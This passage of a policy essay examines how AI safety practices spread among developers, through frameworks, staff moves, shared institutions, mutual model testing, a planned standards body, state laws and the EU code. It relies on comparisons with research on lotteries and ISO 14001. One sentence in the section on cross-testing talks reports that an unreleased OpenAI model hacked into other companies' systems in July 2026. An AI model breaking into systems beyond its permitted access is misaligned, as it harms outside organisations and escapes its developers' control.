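| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
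| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 |

Risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, has the largest gap. It should be the easiest area to copy, because companies can borrow methods from other industries without solving new technical problems. If missing know-how were the main obstacle, we'd expect the largest gap in a more technical area, such as risk analysis. Executives may have less reason to copy governance rules because those rules limit what they can do.

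The gap in risk analysis is the smallest mainly because no company does it well. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and most scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks. A company that compared itself only with its peers would feel no pressure to improve on these points.

In their frameworks, several companies measure their models' risk relative to competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let standards weaken across the industry.

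They also give reasons why public scoring might help. A company can't easily dismiss a practice as impractical when another has already promised it. Detailed scores show each company what it lacks, and a bad reputation could make it harder to hire people or deal with regulators. These effects are plausible, but a single round of scores can't show whether they happen. Someone would need to score the same frameworks again and check whether companies had filled the gaps found in the first round, especially where no law required them to. The scores also measure what companies promise, which can improve without any change in what they do.

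### Criticism from rivals' staff

Researchers at competing developers are well placed to judge each other's work, as staff from other nuclear operators were, and some do so publicly. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a system card. Google faced similar complaints that year about Gemini 2.5 Pro, though mostly from people outside rival companies.

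Both companies later published the missing documents. The criticism may have prompted them, or the documents may simply have been late. Google had published safety documents for earlier models and had its own reasons to keep doing so. xAI's case is more informative because it had done less before. xAI also finished its long-delayed safety framework in August 2025, but it had promised one at the Seoul summit, so the criticism may only have affected the timing.

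Leading companies get this kind of criticism too. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly criticized Anthropic for relying on tests too weak to rule out a dangerous ability to automate AI research. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted Anthropic's tests in this area among its strengths. There is no evidence that Brown's criticism led to the improvement, and Anthropic also had its own policy to comply with.

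A missing system card is easy to criticise because anyone can check whether one exists, and the company can end the complaint by publishing one. Weak tests are harder to criticise because outsiders have to take a rival's word that they are weak, and fixing them takes much longer. A year after the complaints about Grok 4, the institute still found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, including a lack of any data on whether its models could automate AI research.

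## Do nearby offices, shared staff and shared institutions carry practices between AI developers?

Researchers at rival AI developers often know each other well. Many have worked together, live in the same few cities or meet through the same outside organisations. These ties could help a safety practice spread from one company to another, especially if the practice depends on unpublished know-how.

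### Headquarters and the order of the frameworks

If safety practices spread between nearby offices, developers in and around San Francisco, where Anthropic is based, should have published frameworks sooner than developers elsewhere.

| Place after Anthropic | Developer | Headquarters | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI | San Francisco | 3.0 |
| 2 | Google DeepMind | London | 7.9 |
| 3 | Naver | Seongnam, South Korea | 8.9 |
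| 4 | Magic | San Francisco | 9.4 |
| 5 | Meta | Menlo Park, California | 16.5 |
| 6 | G42 | Abu Dhabi | 16.6 |
| 7 | Microsoft | Redmond, Washington | 16.6 |
| 8 | Amazon | Seattle | 16.7 |
| 9 | xAI | Palo Alto, California | 16.7 |
| 10 | Cohere | Toronto | 16.7 |
| 11 | NVIDIA | Santa Clara, California | 16.9 |

Five of the eleven followers are in the San Francisco Bay Area: OpenAI, Magic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA. Their average place in the order is:

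$$\frac{1+4+5+9+11}{5} = 6$$

The average for the six developers elsewhere is exactly the same:

$$\frac{2+3+6+7+8+10}{6} = 6$$

But the result depends on which developers we count as nearby. If we count only those in the city of San Francisco, they are OpenAI and Magic, with an average place of 2.5. Google DeepMind is hard to classify because its parent company is in Mountain View and many of its researchers work in California. Moving it into the Bay Area group changes the averages to 5.3 for the Bay Area and 6.8 for everyone else. If the order were random, the Bay Area group would average 5.3 or earlier about 27% of the time, so this difference is very weak evidence that location mattered.

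A nearby office wasn't enough to make a developer follow quickly, since Meta took more than twice as long as Google DeepMind, and G42, in Abu Dhabi, published only three days after Meta. It wasn't necessary either, because Google DeepMind and Naver both published before Magic. But eleven companies are too few to rule out a modest effect, particularly since seven had the same deadline.

Filters against biological misuse would be a better test of whether practices spread locally than safety frameworks, which developers anywhere can read online. The filters with the clearest dates are those of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, all in the Bay Area. This is consistent with know-how spreading between nearby developers, but London-based Google DeepMind also strengthened its biological protections in 2025, and nobody has published a full list of which developers built such filters and when.

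### Why knowledge stays local

Patents provide a better record of how knowledge travels, because each one cites earlier patents. *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations* (Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson, 1993) used these citations to study whether inventors learn more from people nearby.

The three economists compared each patent that cited an earlier one with a similar patent, from the same field and about the same date, that didn't. They needed this comparison because chip designers, for example, cluster in the same places, so they would often cite their neighbours even if being neighbours made no difference. The citing patents were more likely than the comparison patents to come from the same country, state and metropolitan area as the earlier one, even after the economists left out companies' citations of their own work.

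This comparison depends on how closely the matching was done. Thompson and Fox-Kean (2005) repeated it with much narrower technical fields. They still found that citations tended to stay within a country, but did not find good evidence that citations stayed within a state or city. Some of what had looked like learning from neighbours may have occurred because inventors in the same narrow specialty were working in the same place.

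*Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (Almeida and Kogut, 1999) traced the spread of knowledge through the careers of engineers who held important semiconductor patents. Knowledge stayed local much more in some regions than in others, especially in Silicon Valley, where engineers often changed employers without leaving the area. This suggests that location matters largely because it makes changing jobs easier, as it does for an engineer who can leave OpenAI for Anthropic without moving house.

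California law also helps practices spread by making it easier for employees to move between rivals. Many American states enforce, within limits, non-compete agreements that bar employees from joining a rival for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce nearly all such agreements since the nineteenth century. Employees still can't take trade secrets with them, so a safety engineer may use her general skill at building classifiers in a new job, but not her old employer's code or confidential test results.

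Michigan provides better evidence that these laws matter. It began allowing non-competes in the 1980s, apparently by accident, when it repealed a set of older laws. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) found that inventors there then changed employers less often than inventors in comparable states. English courts will enforce non-competes they consider reasonable, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was using them to keep some of its British staff from joining rivals. If people changing employers are an important way for know-how to spread, it should spread more slowly from London than from San Francisco.

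All of this research is about knowledge that companies wanted. A chip maker that hires a rival's engineer usually wants to use what the engineer knows, but an AI developer may hire someone who knows how to run strict safety tests and then give that person no authority to delay a launch.

### Staff who moved, and what they brought

The clearest example of a practice that Anthropic's founders brought from OpenAI in 2021 is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Dario Amodei had helped develop it at OpenAI, and Anthropic used it on its early models. But OpenAI had already published the method, so Anthropic could have learned the basics without hiring its staff.

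Anthropic's founders can't have brought the safety framework with them from OpenAI, because OpenAI had none when they left. But former OpenAI staff helped develop the idea. Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind responsible scaling policies, had worked with Amodei at OpenAI. This is the strongest evidence in the record that connections between staff spread safety practices, though Christiano was at a non-profit by then, and Anthropic adopted the idea before OpenAI did.

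Most of the other well-known moves are harder to connect to a specific practice. Jan Leike co-led an OpenAI team that worked on how to control AI systems smarter than people. He resigned in May 2024, complaining publicly that safety had lost out to new products, and joined Anthropic that month to do similar research. OpenAI broke up his team and moved its remaining work into other groups. The research programme followed him to Anthropic, but OpenAI lost part of it. When the people who run a practice take it with them, the number of companies using it may not increase.

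John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, also moved to Anthropic in 2024, saying he wanted to focus on alignment research. He left within a year, and he does not seem to have brought any particular safeguard to Anthropic or taken one with him when he left.

A move in the opposite direction would do more to spread Anthropic's practices. In early 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead its preparedness work. OpenAI had published its own framework more than two years earlier, so he can't have introduced it. Later improvements would also be hard to credit to him, because OpenAI's security incidents that summer gave the company strong reasons of its own to change.

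The broader flow of staff also mostly ran towards Anthropic. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers, reported in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were much more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse. If people carry practices from their old employer to their new one, these moves should mainly have brought OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's habits to Anthropic, which would not explain how Anthropic's practices reached its rivals. However, SignalFire counted engineers in general, and one head of safety could influence a company's safety practices more than many engineers.

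Meta is another possible test because in 2025 it hired many researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other rivals for a new laboratory. Its safety framework became more detailed the following year, but legal deadlines could explain that. Most of the new hires were also better known for making models more capable than for making them safe.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) offers an explanation that better fits the direction of these moves. Many recruits tell him that they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that, "almost without fail", those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

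On this account, people spread a practice by turning down jobs at companies that lack it, which then adopt it to compete for staff. Being nearby would matter only because companies that hire from the same pool of people lose candidates to one another. Practices that candidates notice would also be more likely to spread. A candidate may care whether a company has a serious safety policy, but probably won't choose an employer for its marked-up policy revisions, which no rival has copied.

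Amodei names no company and no practice, and he has an interest in showing that Anthropic's example works. Meta presumably lost candidates to Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 and still waited for the Seoul deadline. thezvi finds the effect plausible but points out that candidates may cite Anthropic's safety practices because they want to fit in there, which would give rivals an exaggerated idea of how much recruits care.

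### The Frontier Model Forum and shared evaluators

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in 2024, a year after Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it. The forum publishes guidance on safety frameworks and testing. Its members have also agreed to share information about threats and about weaknesses in their models.

The five members that followed Anthropic have an average place of 4.6 in the order of publication, compared with 7.2 for the six non-members. This gap may reflect an effect of membership, but it could also be chance, since a random order would put the members at least that early about 12% of the time.

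Membership predicts the content of the frameworks much better than their timing. METR looked for nine elements in each framework in December 2025:

| Group | Elements present in each framework | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Five other forum members | 9, 9, 9, 9, 8 | 8.8 |
| Six non-members | 9, 7, 6, 5, 5, 4 | 6.0 |

If we assigned these eleven totals at random, the five members would score this well only about 1.3% of the time. The forum's guidance could explain this, since every member gets the same description of what a framework should contain. But most of the members are also large companies that can afford big policy teams. And METR's list consists of elements that existing frameworks share, so a high total partly measures how closely a framework resembles the early ones, which members wrote.

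G42 is the only non-member with all nine elements. Microsoft invested in G42 in 2024 and took a seat on its board, and the two companies published their frameworks two days apart. Their direct tie could explain this, or both companies could have been meeting the same deadline.

Outside evaluators are another link between companies. METR has tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and government institutes in Britain and the United States test models from several developers. An evaluator that has seen how one company draws out a model's dangerous abilities can ask the next company to use the same methods. Similarly, in the study of backdated stock options, companies that shared a law firm behaved alike. Confidentiality agreements limit how much an evaluator can pass on, but it can still reuse its own tests. xAI's biological filter, which drew on advice from outside organisations, may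 be an example of a practice that spread through outsiders.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models and published the results in August. OpenAI found that Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when they might be wrong, while its own models answered more of them and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that OpenAI's general models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude models to help a simulated user do harm, but that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did better.

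Tests like these could spread a practice by showing each company which tests the other considers important and which weaknesses its own tests missed. But each company tested the other's finished models and didn't see how the other trained them or ran its filters. An embarrassing result could lead a company to fix a problem without adopting any of its rival's methods.

Rivalry also made the arrangement fragile. Wired reported that same August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking Anthropic's terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests.

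OpenAI and Anthropic worked with their lawyers in early 2026 on a contract that would make such access more reliable. The best-sourced account is The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, the contract would be legally binding, give each company access to the other's commercial models, and bar either from keeping the other's data.

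It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic signed the agreement. Rai describes negotiations still under way in September, while The Information's headline describes them as past. According to SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a South Korean news report, one person familiar with the talks didn't know whether the companies had reached a deal before July, when an unreleased OpenAI model hacked into other companies' systems. Both companies declined to comment. The talks are therefore evidence that the two companies were willing to go further than they had in 2025, but not evidence that they went further.

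The deal also wouldn't have covered the model behind the July attack, because it left out unreleased models (华尔街见闻, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, in Chinese). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has proposed a broader arrangement in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several leading Chinese companies would test each other's models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). That would catch problems earlier, but each company would have to show its closest competitors an unreleased product.

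### A standards body for the largest developers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a joint standards body. Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, traces the idea to a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis proposed a US-led organisation modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokerage firms. The three companies have held working-group meetings since July, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026).

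The talks therefore began before Amodei called for industry coordination on 12 September, as The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* also reports. Anyone who saw only the public announcements would think OpenAI and Google had responded to Anthropic within days.

On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Later that month their planned standards body had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release,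 reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors.

A body like this could spread practices that haven't spread by example. If the three companies agreed on a format for incident reports, each would know that the others had to bear the same burden. But nobody had explained how the body would enforce its standards, and the companies hadn't decided whether it should run tests itself. FINRA, which a federal regulator supervises, can fine brokers and bar them from the industry. The AI companies had wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

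李 adds in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the order stalled after the heads of Meta and NVIDIA publicly opposed it. The working group's possible scientific advisers include Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, although the group hadn't formally approached everyone on its list. If either accepted, someone who helped shape the first frameworks would also help write the common standard. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations in response to public concern.

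There is no sign that the body had begun work by the end of November 2026. On 30 November OpenAI was still calling for common industry standards, so that companies that spend longer on safety don't lose out to faster rivals, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

AI companies promised common standards in two other agreements that autumn. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* describes a voluntary White House accord of 29 September, in which six American companies said they "will meet regularly" to set standards and best practices. In November, ten AI companies and six national governments backed a declaration called the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the signatories agreed to develop common technical standards, but Google and Meta hadn't signed.

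| Body or agreement | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Founder | Founder | Founder | Joined in 2024 |
| 2025 tests of each other's models | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Planned standards authority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not expected at first |
| White House accord | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris call | Yes | Yes | No | No |

OpenAI and Anthropic took part in all five, which makes it even harder to separate the effect of shared institutions from that of their shared city and staff. Companies also choose which institutions to join, so shared membership may reflect views on safety they already had in common.

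Competition law may limit how closely AI developers can cooperate. Amodei thinks the companies need a narrow antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, while Lehane sees no need for one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and warned that they could look like "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Paying subscribers had already filed a class action that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an exemption for sharing information about certain dangers, including loss of control and biological threats, but it might not cover an agreement to delay a model.

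If the standards authority opens with only three members, researchers could compare how quickly Meta and xAI adopt its incident-reporting rules. Both companies compete with the members, but Meta, unlike xAI, also belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. If Meta adopted the rules well before xAI, and no law required either to do so, its forum membership would be a plausible reason. But the comparison would cover only two companies, and Meta's larger policy staff could also explain the difference.

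## Are shared borders needed for a practice to spread?

Among the eleven developers that followed Anthropic with a safety framework, those in the San Francisco Bay Area were on average no faster than the rest, though eleven is a small sample. Political scientists have studied how hundreds of laws spread between American states and found that a shared border matters a lot for some and very little for others.

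### Lotteries and the state next door

New Hampshire adopted a state lottery in 1964, and by 1986 another 26 of the 48 contiguous states had followed. Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, used an event-history model to explain when states adopted lotteries. They estimated the chance that a state without a lottery would adopt one in a given year, based on its finances, its elections, its residents' income and religion, and the number of bordering states that already had one.

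The table shows their predictions for a state that is average in other respects. The elections are those for governor.

| Bordering states with a lottery | Year after an election, average finances | Election year, average finances | Election year, poor finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 11.0% | 15.2% |
| 6 | 6.5% | 23.4% | 30.0% |

Berry and Berry concluded that neighbours influence a state more when it already has its own reasons to act. The difference between having six neighbours with lotteries and having none is 28 percentage points in the last column but only 6 in the first. If AI developers behave the same way, a rival's safeguard should most affect companies whose own models already need one.

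That conclusion is less secure than the finding that neighbours matter at all. The first column grows proportionally more than the last, about 65-fold compared with 14-fold. The equation has no term that lets the neighbours' influence vary with a state's finances or elections. The difference between the columns comes from the curve that converts the equation's result into a probability. That curve is nearly flat where the probability is close to zero, so any influence looks small there.

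Berry and Berry had several reasons to expect a state to be more likely to adopt a lottery if its neighbours had one. Officials could see how a lottery worked next door, and politicians could use a neighbour's example to justify one at home. Voters might see a popular lottery across the border and want their own. People living near the border could also drive across to buy tickets, which would send their money to the other state's treasury. Counting the neighbours that have adopted a lottery can't show which of these reasons led a state to follow.

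### Who can cross the border

Berry and Baybeck (2005), in *Using Geographic Information Systems to Study Interstate Competition*, found a way to separate learning from competition. For example, two states might each border one lottery state, the first with a large city ten miles from the border and the second with only empty desert near it. Officials in both states can learn equally well from the neighbour's lottery, but only the first state stands to lose many ticket buyers. The two states should therefore be equally likely to adopt a lottery if lotteries spread through learning, but the first should adopt sooner if they spread through competition.

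Berry and Baybeck used mapping software to measure how many people lived near each border. The more of a state's residents lived close to a lottery state, the more likely that state was to start its own lottery, as Cho and Gimpel (2012) explain in *Geographic Information Systems and the Spatial Dimensions of American Politics*. Berry and Baybeck concluded that lotteries had spread through competition rather than learning.

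The same method showed no evidence of competition in welfare benefits. This is surprising because welfare is the textbook case of a race to the bottom.

An earlier study suggests why. Berry, Fording and Hanson (2003), in *Reassessing the "Race to the Bottom" in State Welfare Policy*, studied the main cash benefit for poor American families between 1960 and 1990. When a state's payments rose above its neighbours', its poverty rate did not jump significantly, so there was little sign of a large inflow of poor people. States cut benefits only slightly when their neighbours did. Other researchers have found that some people move for higher benefits, but moving house is much harder than driving across a border to buy a lottery ticket.

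A shared border matters when something valuable can easily cross it. AI products hardly depend on distance. A customer in Chicago can switch from a Californian model to a Canadian one from her desk, so a developer can lose business to a rival in any market where it sells.

### Leaders on the other side of the country

US states also follow states they don't border. Desmarais, Harden and Boehmke (2014), in *Persistent Policy Pathways*, studied 187 policies with an algorithm that finds states that repeatedly adopt policies soon after another particular state. If Oregon often adopted policies a year or two after California, for example, the algorithm would probably draw a tie from California to Oregon. Between 1960 and 2009, only 10% to 20% of these ties joined states that share a border.

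Most ties cover long distances mainly because most states are far apart, which makes borders look less important than they are. By Berry and Berry's list of neighbours, only about 10% of all pairs among the 48 contiguous states share a border, so about 10% of ties would have joined neighbours if the algorithm had drawn them at random. Bordering states were therefore between no more likely and about twice as likely as other pairs to have a tie.

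Desmarais and colleagues checked the ties by searching newspaper articles since 1981 for the phrase "modeled after" followed by the name of a state. States that the algorithm identified as leaders also appeared more often in these articles, with a correlation of 0.70. The correlation fell to about 0.50 on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of New York and California. New Jersey and Maryland, for example, modelled energy and emissions policies on California's.

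The newspaper check is useful because the algorithm uses only the order of adoption. If two states respond to the same problem at different speeds, the algorithm could wrongly count the slower one as a follower. But large states also get more press coverage, which could explain part of the correlation.

Political similarity may now predict the spread of state laws better than distance does. In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) examined 602 laws from the 1950s to the 2010s and tested whether a state was more likely to adopt a law after unusually many of the states most like it had done so. Larger numbers in the table mean that adoption by those similar states was a better predictor of a state's own adoption.

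| Earlier adopters are | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Similar in their presidential vote | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Under the same party's full control | No consistent effect before the 2000s | 0.64 |

These numbers are on the log-odds scale. Suppose a state has a 5% chance of adopting a law this year when similar states have adopted it at an ordinary rate. Using the 2010s figures, its chance would rise to about 7.4% if nearby states had adopted the law at a far higher rate than usual, and to about 9.1% if states under the same party had.

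In *Who Are Your Neighbors?*, Mallinson (2021) studied 556 policies adopted between 1960 and 2014 and found that the influence of bordering states declined, while that of ideologically similar states stayed fairly stable. DellaVigna and Kim, by contrast, found that the influence of geography held steady while that of politics grew. Part of the disagreement may come from their definitions, since DellaVigna and Kim count the nearest third of all states as nearby, even those that don't share a border. In both studies, politics became more important relative to geography.

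DellaVigna and Kim warn that most of their results aren't causal, because neighbouring states may share a problem or a lobbyist. They have better evidence on party control. In the last two decades of their data, states that moved from divided government to control by one party became more likely to pass laws favoured by that party. The same change made no difference in earlier decades.

### Does distance make officials less interested?

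Officials might follow their neighbours because they think a nearby policy will suit their own area better than a distant one, or because they are more likely to hear about it. Cruz and Pereira, in *Why are Politicians More Likely to Learn From Neighbors?*, reanalysed two field experiments that help explain this. In both, local politicians received the same information wherever they lived.

In one study, 1,103 German mayors and councillors received an invitation to an online seminar on cutting carbon emissions, sent at random by either a German or a British politician. The sender's country made no difference to their interest. In another study, 6,713 local politicians in the United States received an email about an immigration reform in Salt Lake County, Utah. Politicians closer to Utah were no more interested than those farther away, who may have been slightly more interested.

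Cruz and Pereira conclude that proximity works mainly through exposure to information. If they're right, location should matter little for published safety frameworks and more for unpublished know-how. However, signing up for a seminar is a much smaller step than passing a law, so distance could still matter at a later stage.

### How trade spread an environmental standard

Trade can connect organisations that share no border. ISO 14001 is a voluntary international standard for how a company manages its effects on the environment. The company writes an environmental policy, sets its own targets, trains its staff and reviews its progress. Outside auditors certify that this system is in place, but the standard sets no limit on how much the company may pollute.

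Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski found in *Racing to the Bottom?* (2006) that companies were more likely to adopt the standard when it was already common in their country's main export markets. A German manufacturer can't easily inspect every supplier in Thailand, but it can ask for a certificate. Exporters to countries where few companies use the standard have less reason to pay for one.

In related work, Prakash and Potoski found a similar pattern for foreign investment, which increased certification only when the investors came from countries where certification was already common. As with American states, a common cause could explain part of this pattern, because countries tend to trade with and invest in countries like themselves.

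The research on lotteries and on ISO 14001 can be put in the same simplified form:

$$E_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j$$

Here $E_i$ is the outside pressure on place $i$, $a_j$ is how widely place $j$ has adopted the practice, and $w_{ij}$ is how much $j$ matters to $i$. In Berry and Berry's study, $w_{ij}$ is 1 if the two states share a border and 0 otherwise. In Berry and Baybeck's test for competition, $w_{ij}$ depends on how many of $i$'s residents live near $j$. For ISO 14001, $w_{ij}$ is the share of $i$'s exports that goes to $j$.

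For an AI developer, a sensible weight would be the share of its revenue that comes from each place. If the EU were the only place that expected a safety framework, a developer earning 20% of its revenue there would face a pressure of 0.20, and one earning 2% there would face 0.02, wherever they were based. The formula leaves out the option for a developer with little to lose to stop selling in the EU.

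AI already has a close equivalent of ISO 14001 in ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI systems. Outside auditors certify companies against it. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, and Microsoft and Amazon also have certified services. Business customers can ask any supplier for the certificate, so certification could easily spread through trade. But the standard covers AI management in general, so a company could be certified without having strong safeguards against biological misuse.

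### California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI, and no two of them share a border. That alone is very weak evidence that geography played no part, because three states chosen at random from the 48 would include no bordering pair about 73% of the time, based on Berry and Berry's list of neighbours.

Politics is more informative than shared borders. Democrats controlled the governor's office and both houses of the legislature in all three states. Even if a third of all states had such governments, three states chosen at random would all have them only about 4% of the time. The role of politics also fits a simulation by DellaVigna and Kim, in which California introduces a hypothetical policy. If policies spread as they did in the 1990s, this one spreads mostly through the West. If they spread as they did in the 2010s, it reaches the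 Northeast and the rest of the West Coast, while nearby Utah and Arizona become less likely to adopt it.

The wording of the bills gives direct evidence of copying. New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, used vocabulary from SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the year before. For example, both bills aimed to prevent "critical harm". A dataset of enacted laws would miss this influence because California never enacted SB 1047.

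California then enacted SB 53 in September 2025, using different terms. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December after agreeing with legislators to replace much of its text with language based on California's. In her announcement, she described the law as building on California's framework. New York still gave developers less time than California did to report safety incidents, and it planned a new oversight office inside its financial regulator.

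New York therefore provides two kinds of evidence that were missing for most AI developers, borrowed text and an acknowledged source. Illinois is harder to interpret because it acted after both other states, so any wording that all three laws share could have come from either one.

Fear of losing AI companies to a neighbour probably doesn't explain the copying. New York's law applies to models offered in the state, so a developer couldn't escape it by moving its office to New Jersey. The cost of complying with different rules in different places is more relevant. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers that had signed the EU's code of practice as complying with California's requirements too. Companies that operate in many places have good reason to want each new law to match the last one, even if they would have preferred no law.

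### The EU code of practice

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, after New York's legislature passed its bill and before Newsom signed SB 53. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories agree to write a safety framework and give regulators a report on each model's risks and safeguards.

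American developers had been publishing similar documents since 2023, so the practice seems to have spread from companies to a government an ocean away. The independent experts who drafted the code also consulted developers. One of them, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had helped set up the UK's AI Safety Institute, so ideas from the British summits may have reached the code through people as well as documents.

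It's hard to tell whether California also borrowed from the EU. Both sets of rules involve safety frameworks, but in both cases the idea could have come from frameworks that already existed. SB 53 also drew on a report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned from experts after vetoing SB 1047. Only a distinctive phrase or unusual requirement that appeared first in the EU's code would be good evidence of copying.

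Access to the European market didn't persuade every developer to accept the code. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still obey the AI Act. The law can therefore reach foreign companies more reliably than the voluntary code does, although companies that don't sign may choose another way to comply.

### Developers outside the United States and Britain

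Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, and nine of them are based outside the United States and Britain. The table shows which of the nine had published a safety framework for their frontier models by December 2025.

| Home country | Had published | Had not published |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere | |
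| France | | Mistral |
| China | | Zhipu, Minimax, 01.AI |

Three of these nine had published, compared with nine of the eleven American and British signatories. If home country made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction only about 4% of the time. But much of the gap comes from the three Chinese companies, none of which had published. Without them, three of six foreign signatories had published, and chance would produce a gap at least as large as the remaining one about 21% of the time. American signatories also include most of the largest developers, which have more staff to write such documents.

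South Korea and the United Arab Emirates each have one company that published and one that didn't, so location alone can't explain the difference in either country.

The summit was probably the main reason Naver published its framework. South Korea co-hosted the summit, and Naver published four weeks later, nearly eight months before the deadline. Domestic law couldn't have required the framework, because the South Korean parliament didn't pass its main AI law until December 2024. Naver also doesn't seem to have copied a rival closely. Instead of Anthropic's safety levels, the framework uses separate methods for loss of control and for misuse, and it judges misuse partly by a system's purpose. It also lacks several elements that the early frameworks shared, though Naver may still have learned from them.

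Samsung's decision to cover only AI on its own devices may reflect its business more than a lack of interest in safety, since it makes most of its money from hardware.

G42 is more plausibly a case of market access. Microsoft's investment in the company came with an agreement that gave the American and Emirati governments assurances about security and responsible AI. G42 also needed American licences to import the most advanced chips, and its chief executive had already said it would phase out Chinese hardware to reassure American partners. G42 therefore had a strong reason to adopt a practice that Americans would recognise.

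The Technology Innovation Institute makes this explanation less certain. Like G42, it is in Abu Dhabi and signed the same commitments. It also trained some of its Falcon models on Amazon's cloud, but it published no framework, so dependence on American technology was not enough by itself to produce one. Unlike G42, however, the institute had no American company on its board. Microsoft's investment in G42 also differs from the investments that spread ISO 14001, because Microsoft hadn't yet published a framework of its own.

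Domestic bodies seem to have influenced Chinese developers more than foreign rivals have. China has regulated public generative AI services since 2023 and requires security assessments for some of them, with a heavy emphasis on content the government forbids. In December 2024, a Chinese industry alliance released its own AI safety commitments, which DeepSeek and other leading companies signed. They cover testing, safety teams and transparency, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace noted that they closely resembled the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek had not signed the Seoul commitments, so a practice from them may have reached it through the Chinese version.

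A fuller version followed in July 2025, when the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing frontier risks. Much like the American frameworks, it sets warning thresholds and red lines for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The idea had reached China even though commercial developers there had not published their own frameworks. Competitive pressure can't easily explain this, because the laboratory sells far less to OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers than a company like DeepSeek does.

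Foreign customers may have less influence over Chinese developers than over the exporters that adopted ISO 14001. A German manufacturer can refuse to buy parts from a supplier without a certificate. But DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers let anyone download their models, so a German company can run one on its own computers without paying the developer. That company can't press the developer to publish a safety framework by refusing to buy.

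## Did other developers match Anthropic's 2026 pledge to admit outside evaluators?

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company. He presented this as the first of three steps towards slowing the industry down. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the same day that his company would match the promise. Both companies have since announced their arrangements.

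### Support within hours

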